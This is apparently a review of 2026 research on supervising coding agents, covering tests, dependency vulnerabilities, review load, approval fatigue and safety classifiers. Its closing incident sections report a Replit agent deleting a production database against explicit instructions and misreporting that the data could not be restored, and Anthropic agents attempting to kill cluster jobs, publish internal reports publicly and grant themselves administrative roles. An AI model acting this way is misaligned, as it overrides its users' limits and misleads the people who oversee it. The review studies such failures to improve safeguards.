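A trace is good evidence that an agent took part. For *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) inspected 500 commits (saved sets of changes) that their rules had attributed to agents, and all 500 attributions were correct. That check can't show how many agent commits the rules missed. If someone renames the branch, removes the co-author line or pastes code from a chat window, the commit is counted as human. Milanese and colleagues warn that such errors could distort a comparison in either direction, because whether an agent leaves a trace may depend on the project and the type of change. A trace also doesn't show how much of the code the agent wrote.

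Adoption figures based on traces are therefore probably too low. *Agentic Much?*, cited by Milanese and colleagues, found traces of agents in 22–29% of 128,018 active GitHub repositories as of February 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of all pull requests at 224 organisations with AI projects by the end of its study period. The numbers are growing quickly. In Milanese and colleagues' own 16-month sample, 40% of the agents' pull requests were merged in the last two months.

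### Task, project and earlier review

Agents and people often do different work. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found that developers mostly use agents for repetitive, well-structured tasks. If agents' changes contain fewer bugs than people's, the reason may be that agents get easier tasks.

Milanese and colleagues found that, within a typical project and for changes of the same size, 55.0% of agents' pull requests changed test code, compared with 45.8% of human ones. When all the pull requests in their sample were pooled, the rates were almost equal (60.1% for agents and 59.4% for people), because the agents' pull requests came mostly from projects that test less.

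Review also affects the comparison, because a study of merged pull requests includes only the changes that a project accepted, with any corrections that reviewers asked for. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' collection of Python projects, maintainers merged 90% of Codex's pull requests but only 38% of Devin's. The merged Devin changes may therefore have gone through a much stricter selection, or developers may have inspected Codex's work before they opened a pull request. Maintainers who want to know whether supervision works would need to measure this earlier review, but repository records rarely show how thorough it was.

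### Dependencies in agents' pull requests

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in AIDev-pop across seven package ecosystems. For each package that a pull request added or updated, they checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public when the pull request was opened. The last three rows of the table are calculated from their counts.

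| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.5%) | 659 (1.6%) |
| Share of these with a patched version available | 87% | 83% |
| Share of these that need a new major version | 37% | 13% |
| Vulnerable choices avoided by taking the patched version | about 800 | about 550 |
| Critical vulnerabilities per 1,000 dependencies | 7.7 | 7.6 |
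| Vulnerable choices per 100 pull requests | 2.8 | 10.0 |

Agents chose a vulnerable version about one and a half times as often as people did per dependency. The rate of critical vulnerabilities was practically the same, so the extra ones were of high, moderate or low severity. People chose more vulnerable versions per pull request, because their pull requests in this sample changed almost ten dependencies each and the agents' fewer than two. The rate per dependency is the relevant figure for a reviewer looking at one new package, but a maintainer who wants to know how much risk agents add to the project also needs to know how many packages they add.

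The row on major versions suggests that agents tend to choose much older releases. That would fit the YUL experiment, in which agents often wrote version numbers from memory. A major update can break existing code, so these choices also take more work to correct later.

People also removed more known vulnerabilities. Their dependency changes removed one in 1,975 cases and introduced one in 659, while the agents' changes removed 826 and introduced 924. Someone has to ask an agent for a security update, and people may keep that job for themselves, so the difference doesn't show that agents are bad at repairs. Singla and colleagues don't know whether the two groups had similar tasks, and they present the human figures only as a "contextual baseline".

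A merge gate that looks up known vulnerabilities could flag all 924 vulnerable versions the agents chose. In about 800 cases, the agent could switch to a patched version. For the other 124, a person would need to choose another package or accept the risk. Some of these pull requests were never merged, and some of the vulnerable code may never run, so 924 is a count of risky proposals, not of defects that reached production.

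Twist and Zhang examined 26,760 agent pull requests from the same dataset and found that only 345 of them (1.3%) added a new dependency. One pull request could add many packages at once, especially if it set up a new project, and the 345 pull requests added 2,128 between them. The 1.3% isn't directly comparable with Singla and colleagues' 2.5%, which is a share of dependencies rather than pull requests and includes updates to packages that a project already used. Twist and Zhang also left out lockfiles and covered four languages instead of seven ecosystems.

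These definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. Singla and colleagues classified 45% of the agents' 53,277 changes as additions. That is about 24,000, eleven times as many as Twist and Zhang found in a largely overlapping sample. The pull requests that Twist and Zhang left out would have to contain more than three additions each to make up the difference. Twist and Zhang also found additions in only 9 of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which is surprisingly low because 38% imported an external library and small packages are very common in those languages. Their program may have missed some additions, or Singla and colleagues' program may have counted some packages several times, for example in repositories with many manifests. Until someone checks both methods on the same pull requests, the shares are safer to rely on than either total.

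Twist and Zhang also found that agents specified a version for 75% of new dependencies, with rates ranging from 47% in C# to 100% in Go and TypeScript. A specified version can still be old or vulnerable. Most of the commonly added packages were test frameworks and development tools, which usually don't end up in the released product. A vulnerability in such a package is often less serious, but malware is just as dangerous because it runs on the developer's machine.

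### What agents do to a project's tests

Milanese and colleagues compared tests in 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories. Agents took part in 18,375 of these. Every repository had at least ten pull requests with agents and ten without, so the researchers could compare agents and people within the same project and adjust for the size of the change.

Agents added a new test in about 7 to 10 more of every 100 pull requests. They modified existing tests in 5 to 8 fewer and deleted them in 1 to 4 fewer. The researchers' plausible explanation is that an agent can write a new test from the change at hand, but has to work out what an old test was for before revising it. Developers may also ask agents to write new tests more often than to maintain existing ones.

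Neglecting old tests could matter in security-critical code. Suppose a team shortens the life of its password-reset links from 30 minutes to 15. An old test checking that links are refused after 31 minutes still passes, but it would also pass if somebody forgot to change the limit. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests like this one, which still pass but don't check the new behaviour. An agent that stops once all tests pass has no reason to open such a test. The researchers suggest explicitly asking agents to review the existing tests for any code they change.

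The agents' new tests had about the same number of assertions as those of human developers and exercised about the same number of methods. In the sample, 6.4% of the agents' new tests contained no explicit check of the result, compared with 10.6% of the human ones. Part of that difference may come from human developers putting their checks in helper functions, which the count did not include.

The researchers also found that 0.79% of the tests that agents modified had lost their only explicit check, compared with 0.49% of those that people modified. Most cases came from a few projects, and in some of these, agents removed the check far more often than people did. Some cases may be harmless because the check moved into a helper function. A merge gate can flag these changes, and a person could read them all because there would be few.

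Test coverage did not clearly differ between agents' and humans' pull requests. In those that changed both tests and other code, the tests executed 51.3% of the agents' new lines and 48.1% of the humans', but the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 percentage points lower for agents to 9 points higher. In pull requests that changed only tests, the agents' tests covered 11 percentage points less of the classes they exercised than human tests did. Only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both groups, so that result needs confirmation. Dipongkor and colleagues, whom Milanese and colleagues cite, found that agents' tests raised the coverage of newly added lines in only 36% of Java and 23% of Python pull requests that changed both code and tests.

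### Where the studies of tests disagree

Hora and Robbes studied more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. They too found that agents change tests more often, in 23% of their commits compared with 13% of others. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock (a stand-in for a real component), compared with 26% of the others. Milanese and colleagues detected no such difference in Java. They estimated that the odds of a new test creating a mock were between 39% lower and 19% higher for agents, while Hora and Robbes's percentages correspond to odds about 60% higher.

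Differences in method could account for this. Hora and Robbes counted any new name in a test file that contained a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". Milanese and colleagues counted only calls that create a mock inside a test, and left out mocks shared by a whole test class. Milanese and colleagues also compared tests of the same length in the same project, whereas Hora and Robbes's headline figures pool all projects. A commit that adds ten tests has more chances to include a mock than a commit that adds one. Mocking habits may also differ between Java and the other languages. Hora and Robbes's result is a good reason to check the mocks in an agent's tests, but it's weak evidence that agents use more of them than people would in the same situation.

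In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) examined the assertions in Python test files from AIDev. They classified an assertion as strong if it checks for a specific value or error, and as weak if it checks only that something exists or is true. About 85% of the agents' assertions and 88% of the human ones were strong. However, the researchers say a direct comparison is invalid because their classification program couldn't properly read assertions written in the style of pytest, a popular testing tool. The program found assertions it could classify in only 7% of the human files.

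The same study found that agents test more edge cases, which are unusual inputs such as zero or an empty list. Zero appeared in 27.7% of cases for agents and 11.2% for people. These figures need some caution because the program found no negative numbers in either group, which is hard to believe. It probably missed them because it searches for the single constant −1, but Python represents −1 as a minus sign applied to the number 1. The program also missed any edge case that was first stored in a variable.

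Agents' tests contained more patterns that can make a test flaky, meaning that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. For example, they used random values and files more often. Jhanglani and colleagues planned to run a sample of the tests 100 times each but report only the patterns, so the actual rate of flaky tests is unknown. A higher rate would be a security problem, because developers soon learn to ignore a test that fails for no reason.

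None of the three studies checked whether the tests' expected results were right. The earlier test that accepts a reset link after 30 hours would count as good by their measures, because it adds coverage, contains a clear check and uses no mocks.

### Bugs and vulnerabilities in merged code

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues come closer to counting escaped defects. They looked for commits that had introduced a bug in 2,275 merged agent pull requests and 2,275 merged human ones from popular Python projects. Researchers usually find such commits by tracing the lines corrected in a later bug fix back to the change that last altered them. The agents' pull requests introduced bugs about as often as the human ones or less often, and most of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

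This is moderately good news for projects that accept agents' work after review. It doesn't show what the review contributed, because the researchers had no unreviewed changes to compare. The follow-up period was also short. Codex, which produced almost two thirds of the agent pull requests in the larger collection, came out in May 2025, and data collection ended that November. Most of the agents' changes therefore had six months or less for someone to find and fix a bug, which is especially short for security defects.

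Another study by He and colleagues, summarised by Milanese and colleagues, had less favourable results. It compared projects that had adopted the agent Cursor with similar projects that hadn't. The adopters worked much faster for a while, but their code became more complex and produced more static-analysis warnings, and these effects persisted after the gain in speed had faded. Many such warnings turn out to be harmless, but complex code is harder to review, so a change that causes no bug itself may make reviewers more likely to miss a later one.

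Two further studies looked at security specifically. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, identified 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 from agents. Even these introduced weaknesses, and the same few kept recurring:

- inefficient search patterns, which an attacker can use to make a program extremely slow
- injection flaws, where the program treats an attacker's input as a command
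- path traversal, where a manipulated file name leads to files outside the permitted folder

Static-analysis tools have rules for all three, so a merge gate is a sensible place to look for them.

*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examines agents' "silent" pull requests, which projects merged or rejected without discussion. Depending on the agent, 93–100% of them caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. A pull request that removes one vulnerability and adds another also has a net change of zero, so more of them may have introduced vulnerabilities than the net figures show. A pull request's effect on security had no detectable influence on whether the project accepted it. If reviewers had been catching new vulnerabilities, they should have rejected those changes more often. There were few such cases, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but it found no sign that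 quick, silent decisions keep vulnerabilities out.

### Why a rising count of CVEs is not a rate

A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Researchers at Georgia Tech count the CVEs they can trace to AI-generated code. The advantage of this count over most of the other studies is that every entry is a real vulnerability in released software.

However, a rising CVE count doesn't show that AI-generated code is becoming less secure. Suppose that over a year the count rises from 10 to 30 a month, while agent-written changes rise from 1 million to 4 million a month. The rate would fall from 10 to 7.5 CVEs per million changes. Such growth is realistic, since so many of the agents' pull requests in Milanese and colleagues' sample came from the last two months. Even a correct rate would need to be compared with the rate for similar human-written code.

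A vulnerability published this month may come from code that an agent wrote a year ago, when agents made far fewer changes. Dividing this month's vulnerabilities by this month's changes would therefore understate how often agents introduce them. The count can also rise without any change in the code, because agents label their work more consistently or because more people are searching for vulnerabilities, often with AI tools. It leaves out vulnerabilities from agents that leave no trace.

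The individual entries may be more useful than the total, because a reviewer could examine each one to see whether a dependency check, a test of the original requirement or a security review would have stopped the vulnerability. Fifty cases examined this carefully would be more informative for a project than a graph of monthly totals.

### Review under a growing load

Supervision also depends on whether people have time for it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that introduced a "2x mandate" for AI-assisted development. As the share of AI-authored pull requests grew to about 90%, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

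The company kept up by relying less on human review rather than by reviewing faster. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents reported an increase in pull requests that needed review.

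The project in the earlier example had 20 defects in 200 changes a year, and its reviewers caught 60% of the defects in the changes they reviewed. By the formula for escaped defects, about 9 defects would escape if they reviewed 89% of the changes. If the number of changes doubled and the reviewed share fell to 68%, about 24 of the 40 defects would escape, two and a half times as many.

The AI reviewer could make up for much of this. If it reads the shares of changes given above and catches 70% of the defects that people miss, escaped defects rise only from about 8 to 10. If it catches 30%, they rise from about 9 to 18. The 70% figure isn't absurd, because the agents that Sun and colleagues asked to check their own code did about that well. But the calculation generously assumes that the AI reviewer's misses are unrelated to the human reviewers' and that people who approve without comment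 still catch 60% of defects.

The company's reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, give a partial picture of code quality. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer were 1.4 times as high, while all pull requests per developer were 1.8 times as high. The share of changes that were reverted therefore fell by about a fifth. It should have risen if quality had collapsed, so this is evidence against the view that less human review and more AI-written code must lead to a lot of broken software.

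Reverts are weaker evidence about security. Developers revert a change when something visibly breaks, usually soon after the merge, but a missing permission check causes no visible failure. Agents also make it easy to fix a mistake with another change instead of reverting it, so the same number of mistakes might produce fewer reverts. Even on the favourable reading, reverts per developer rose by 40%, and the total number of defects matters more to users of a login service than the number per change.

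When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and allowed for size, the AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, so reviewers were not simply approving them. Review can be much lighter in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with an AI agent received no review or comment from anyone other than the contributor. In Milanese and colleagues' sample, half of the agents' pull requests were merged within 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for the human ones. The typical repository in that sample had only three contributors, so there may have been nobody else to review the changes.

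A few very active contributors may also account for much of the missing review. *Comprehension Audits* found that the share of pull requests with a human review was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes, but the gap disappeared when weighted by contributor. If a few contributors are responsible, a project may not need a special rule for every AI-assisted change. It could start by checking who merges many changes without review by a second person, and require code-owner approval for any change to critical code, whoever submits it.

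### Comparing projects with and without the restrictions

These studies compare agents with people, or one company before and after it adopted AI on a large scale. None compares projects that have the restrictions with similar projects that don't. Milanese and colleagues found that the difference between agents and people varied greatly from project to project. They list strict reviews and instruction files for agents among the possible reasons, but they didn't examine either. An average across projects can therefore combine strict projects with careless ones.

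Much of the data for a direct comparison already exists. Singla and colleagues' method can measure the share of vulnerable versions among new dependencies, and a repository's history usually shows when a project added a merge gate that looks up known vulnerabilities. Difference-in-differences, the method used in the study of Cursor, would also work for a restriction such as this gate. Suppose the vulnerable share falls from 2.5% to 1.0% in projects that add the gate, and from 2.5% to 2.0% over the same period in similar projects without it, perhaps because the models have improved. The estimated effect of the gate is the difference between the two falls, or one percentage point.

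A similar study of AI policies or cooldowns would be harder to interpret, because a project that adopts a rule when its problems are at their worst, as LLVM may have done, will often improve anyway. Researchers would need to match it with projects that had the same problems but adopted no rule, and to check that people follow the rule.

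## Surveys and incident reports on supervision in practice

A repository shows what code people merged, but not which commands they let an agent run or how closely they read its requests before approving them. To find out, researchers have to survey developers, analyse the agents' usage records or study incidents.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. (The security benchmark in an earlier section, whose first author is also called Wu, is a separate study.) The researchers asked about code review and action approval separately. For each of seven types of action, such as reading secret files, using the internet or running destructive commands, respondents said how often they approved it without close review.

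Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 65 (67%) of the 97 others. This six-point difference could easily be chance. The counts are compatible with a rate among careful reviewers anywhere from 19 points lower to 7 points higher than among the others, so the survey can't show that the two groups behave alike. But it does show that developers who carefully review an agent's code may still pay little attention to the actions it takes while writing that code.

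It's reasonable to approve some requests without close review, such as a request to list the files in a folder. But 21% of respondents often did so when an agent asked to read secrets or other sensitive files, the lowest figure for any of the seven types. The highest was 36%, for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools.

Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, less often approved four of the more dangerous types of action without close review: reading secrets, using personal or confidential data, changing deployment or production settings, and running destructive or privileged commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. Another possible explanation is that some people are more careful about everything they can see.

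The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Of the respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This second gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

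This result is a good reason not to assume that people in critical projects supervise agents more closely because the stakes are higher. It does not show that safety-critical work makes people careless, however. Respondents classified their own work, and "operational harm" could include a warehouse system that stops for an afternoon. These developers may also work in locked-down environments where approving a command is less risky, or may watch the agent instead of reading its prompts.

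### Autonomy depends mostly on the developer

Respondents also rated how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Testing received a 4 or 5 most often, from 53% of developers, compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning.

Developers seem to supervise agents least in testing, where a person's knowledge of the correct result is especially valuable. In the experiments on generated tests, models often wrote tests that passed only if the code kept its faults. Giving agents this freedom is understandable, because tests are tedious to write and a bad test doesn't break the product.

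The activity explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained about 28%. The rest was a mixture of individual choices and measurement error. How closely an agent is supervised therefore seems to depend much more on the developer than on the activity. A project that wants stricter supervision for its authentication code can't rely on its developers to arrive at the same rule by themselves.

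Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Of all respondents, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, 53% restricted what the agent could access, and 50% required an additional human review for high-risk changes. Only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions, so in most cases nobody could check afterwards what the agent had done after an inattentive approval.

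Most respondents (69%) also agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents generate, and half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Yet 83% said agents reduced their workload. These answers could both be true if agents save more time on writing code than they add in checking it. Respondents rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding more often than any other activity.

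### Sampling, screening and self-report

Wu and colleagues recruited respondents in August and September 2026, at first mostly through LinkedIn and personal referrals. They then used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to reach people outside North America. They paid six dollars for each valid response. The sample of developers was not random, and those who answered may be unusually interested in agents.

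Paid online surveys attract fraud, and this one received many suspicious answers. The researchers started with 583 submissions and first removed 122 for reasons such as missing answers, failed attention checks and duplicates, including five from self-identified bots or language models. They then removed 251 that took under 13 minutes, because completion times formed a fast group and a slow group that overlapped at about that point. After a manual check, they excluded another seven, including one that began "A strong survey response would be:".

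The screening left 203 responses, about a third of the original number. It kept 25% of the LinkedIn and referral group and 87% of the Prolific group. The main results pointed in the same direction in both groups, which is reassuring. But the time limit may also have removed real developers who answer quickly. These could well be the same people who approve commands quickly, in which case the survey understates the problem.

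Self-reports can also be inaccurate because people like to appear careful, and few can remember how closely they read a prompt three weeks ago. The survey didn't ask whether respondents had configured their agent to allow certain commands permanently, so a developer who had switched off nearly all the prompts could truthfully report never approving one carelessly. Because everyone answered only once, the survey also can't show what causes what. People may approve code they don't understand because supervision is demanding, or they may find supervision more demanding because they don't understand the code.

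### What developers at Microsoft would accept

*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 448 Microsoft developers about where they did and did not want AI in their work. The researchers sorted the answers into five levels of autonomy, on a scale similar to the one in the first section, and looked for two boundaries. The first is where the AI starts to produce work that a person must approve. The second is where approval becomes optional and the person has only a veto.

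Most developers accepted AI that produces work under their oversight. They were less willing to let it act if they felt accountable for the result, but more willing to let it make decisions when a task was mentally demanding. Security work often involves both accountability and mental effort, so developers can be inclined both to keep control and to delegate.

People's practice may also differ from what they accept in principle. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the autonomy that developers said they actually granted varied little between activities. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more in practice than the stakes of each task.

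*To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) examines which AI tools Microsoft developers want. Among the 155 who wrote in detail about quality and risk, 44.5% wanted a tool that generates tests for each change. They said the tool must not certify that its own tests are correct or complete, commit them automatically, or decide what counts as correct behaviour. One developer wrote that "you must not have a GenAI system to evaluate itself".

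These conditions match the experimental evidence on tests that models derive from faulty code. The 44.5% is the share who wanted the tool, and the paper doesn't report how many demanded the conditions. In *What Should I Do?* (2026), about nine in ten participants endorsed a guideline under which AI writes the tests and states its uncertainty, while developers keep ownership of testing. The figure therefore doesn't measure support for developer ownership alone.

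The two papers by Choudhuri and colleagues evidently report the same survey, so they don't independently confirm each other. Both describe a survey sent to 8,000 Microsoft developers that received 1,193 responses, and the same exclusions leave 860 people in both. The paper on autonomy also excludes 412 of those people because their written answers had too little content. The survey was carried out in July 2025 at one company that sells AI tools, when many developers had used coding agents for only a few months. Its results are a useful list of conditions that experienced people consider important, but they don't show whether meeting those conditions reduces defects.

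### What usage records show

Unlike survey answers, an agent's records don't depend on what developers remember or think it polite to say. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the default setting still required manual approval of each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

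The most experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the point where it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign that, as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong.

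That is plausible for the quality of the work, but less so for security. The most common reason for interrupting an agent was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Someone who sees the agent misunderstand a request usually has time to stop it, whereas a command that deletes a database or sends out a password can finish before anyone can intervene.

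Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users who approve actions automatically can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would increase somewhat even if people paid no more attention than before.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily improving safety. The company has an interest in this conclusion, since it benefits when customers let agents work for longer, but its later data on approval prompts lend the argument some support.

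### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people have to approve one request after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97 in 100 were harmless.

A better test is to insert a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. At some point in each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

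The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no data of their own to lose, so developers might be more careful in their own projects. The decline within a session may also be exaggerated, because people who click through quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. But even if real developers were three times as attentive, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

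The automatic classifier that Anthropic now uses by default blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The human testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, compared with about 16 if the two checks' misses had been unrelated. Adding an ordinary human prompt to the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. These are small numbers from a company testing its own product, and the comparison leaves out how many harmless commands the classifier blocks. Still, they are an example of a second check adding much less than its own catch rate would suggest.

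Many users skip some or all of the permission prompts. In June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. 43% of users had rules that allow any Python program or something similar, and a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed.

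Smaller studies of other tools found the same behaviour. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, and only 3 read them carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools stop treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because someone who has allowed a command ten times may just be tired of being asked.

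Code review may suffer from a similar effect. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews. As they did more of these reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the number of comments on individual lines fell by 22%. The pull requests did not get smaller, and in the same repositories the approval rate for human pull requests fell. Some of the change could reflect justified trust in agents that usually do good work. The figures don't show whether the reviewers missed more defects.

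| Source | Measure | With little experience or few prompts | With more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage records | Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Anthropic, usage records | Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |
| Anthropic, test with paid testers | Dangerous commands refused | About 17% | About 5% |
| *Habituation at the Gate* | Approval rate for agents' pull requests | Starting level | 14.5 points higher |

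Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a trend that seems to contradict this. In their sample of GitHub projects, the share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human pull requests. Both trends can be real, since projects may have started to review more of the agents' work while individual reviewers looked at each change less closely.

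The result also depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer. In 40.1% of agent pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the change, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. Agent pull requests receive more independent review than human ones if that developer counts, and less otherwise. Security-critical software needs an independent reviewer, so that developer should not count there.

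### Fewer approvals in better places

Removing most approval prompts to conserve people's attention might triple the share of dangerous commands they catch, but they would still miss the great majority. In Anthropic's test, even people who had seen few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands, so the remaining prompts would also have to be easier to judge.

Many current permission prompts are almost impossible to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes give people much more information. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a prompt asks for permission to run `python3 setup.py` without showing the code in that file.

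People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. Most of the plan rejections probably concern the approach and not security, so the difference doesn't prove that people would catch a dangerous step in a plan. But someone who is already reading a plan critically has at least a chance of noticing that it involves the production database. The weakness of plan approval is that an agent may later run a command that wasn't in the plan.

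People can also write rules in advance, when they have time to think. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with an imaginary assistant that took 18 actions over one simulated day, sorting email and organising a trip. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, the assistant carried out actions it judged to fit the request and asked about the others. A third group set standing rules before the day began. Summarising the results for 113 participants, Salerno and colleagues report that the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Most of the actions that went too far had explicit human approval at the time.

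So making a decision earlier doesn't automatically improve it. The participants were ordinary users writing rules for an unfamiliar assistant. A security team writing rules for a whole company should do better. It can also test its rules on old sessions before relying on them, which individual users seldom do.

For a security-critical project, the evidence favours dividing actions into three groups:

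- The agent may edit files and run tests in a sandbox without asking, since the project can discard the results.
- Managed settings deny actions that should never happen, such as deleting production data.
- A person decides about the few remaining actions, such as adding a dependency or changing the deployment settings, and sees what will change as well as the command.

On the login service from the earlier example, this might leave five decisions a day instead of a hundred. Wu and colleagues recommend something similar, and 65% of their respondents wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. The third group may be small, because only 0.8% of agents' actions in Anthropic's public API data appeared to be irreversible, though those data cover many kinds of work besides programming. But a model classified those actions individually, and some harm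 is easy to underestimate. For example, reading a password file changes nothing on the computer but can leak passwords, which cannot be made secret again.

Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement as a whole. A trial could give developers the same tasks with either a prompt for every action or the three groups, and plant a few dangerous actions in both conditions. The researchers would have to count the dangerous actions that went ahead without a prompt as well as those that developers approved, because a system that rarely prompts developers will have few bad approvals even if it lets many dangerous actions through.

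Anthropic still advises people to review Claude Code's actions themselves when a change to production infrastructure could have serious consequences, even though people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in a test. The advice makes sense if the review is a separate task with time set aside for it, rather than one more prompt in the middle of other work.

### An invented package in 237 repositories

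Incident reports describe in detail how supervision fails, which surveys cannot do. The best-documented case of an invented package name spreading between projects is `react-codeshift`, which Charlie Eriksen describes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* on the website of the security company Aikido.

On 17 October 2025, a developer added 47 AI-generated "skills" to a public repository. A skill is a text file of instructions that an agent loads when needed. At least two of these files told agents to run a package called `react-codeshift`, which didn't exist. A model had apparently merged the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Other people copied the repository, and by January 2026 the nonexistent package's name was in 237 repositories, including one with the instructions translated into Japanese.

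Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026 with an empty package, before an attacker could. New packages normally get a burst of downloads from automated scanners and then none, but this one kept getting between one and four a day. Eriksen interprets these as attempts by agents to follow the instructions, which is reasonable, though download counts don't identify who or what downloaded the package.

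The command in the skill files, `npx`, restricts installation by asking for confirmation first, but it shows only the package's name, which was plausible. Nobody appears to have reviewed the skill files as carefully as code, and nobody checked whether the package existed.

The case also shows a gap in the usual dependency checks. A merge gate that reads the manifest and the lockfile would have found nothing, because the package name was only in a text file. A hook that looks up packages would have blocked it until 14 January, but after that only a minimum package age or a search for the official tool would have stopped it.

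The 237 repositories reflect one mistake that people copied many times, rather than separate failures of review. About 100 were direct copies of the first, and one user had put the file into more than 30 repositories. None was a major project, and nobody was harmed.

### A deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had instructed the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's production database, which contained records of more than 1,200 executives. The agent also reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

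The agent was restricted only by an instruction in the conversation, and no barrier kept it from the live data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, the same mistake would destroy only test data.

Code review would have come too late to help. A permission prompt might not have helped either, because many testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. The case therefore supports limiting an agent's credentials more strongly than it supports asking people to approve more of its actions.

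### Cases without approval of each action

Anthropic describes three agent actions that its classifier stopped inside the company, where nobody approves each command. In the most serious, an agent tried to end processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and delete training jobs that used hundreds of processors. Another agent tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed. The third needed to set up read access to bills and tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

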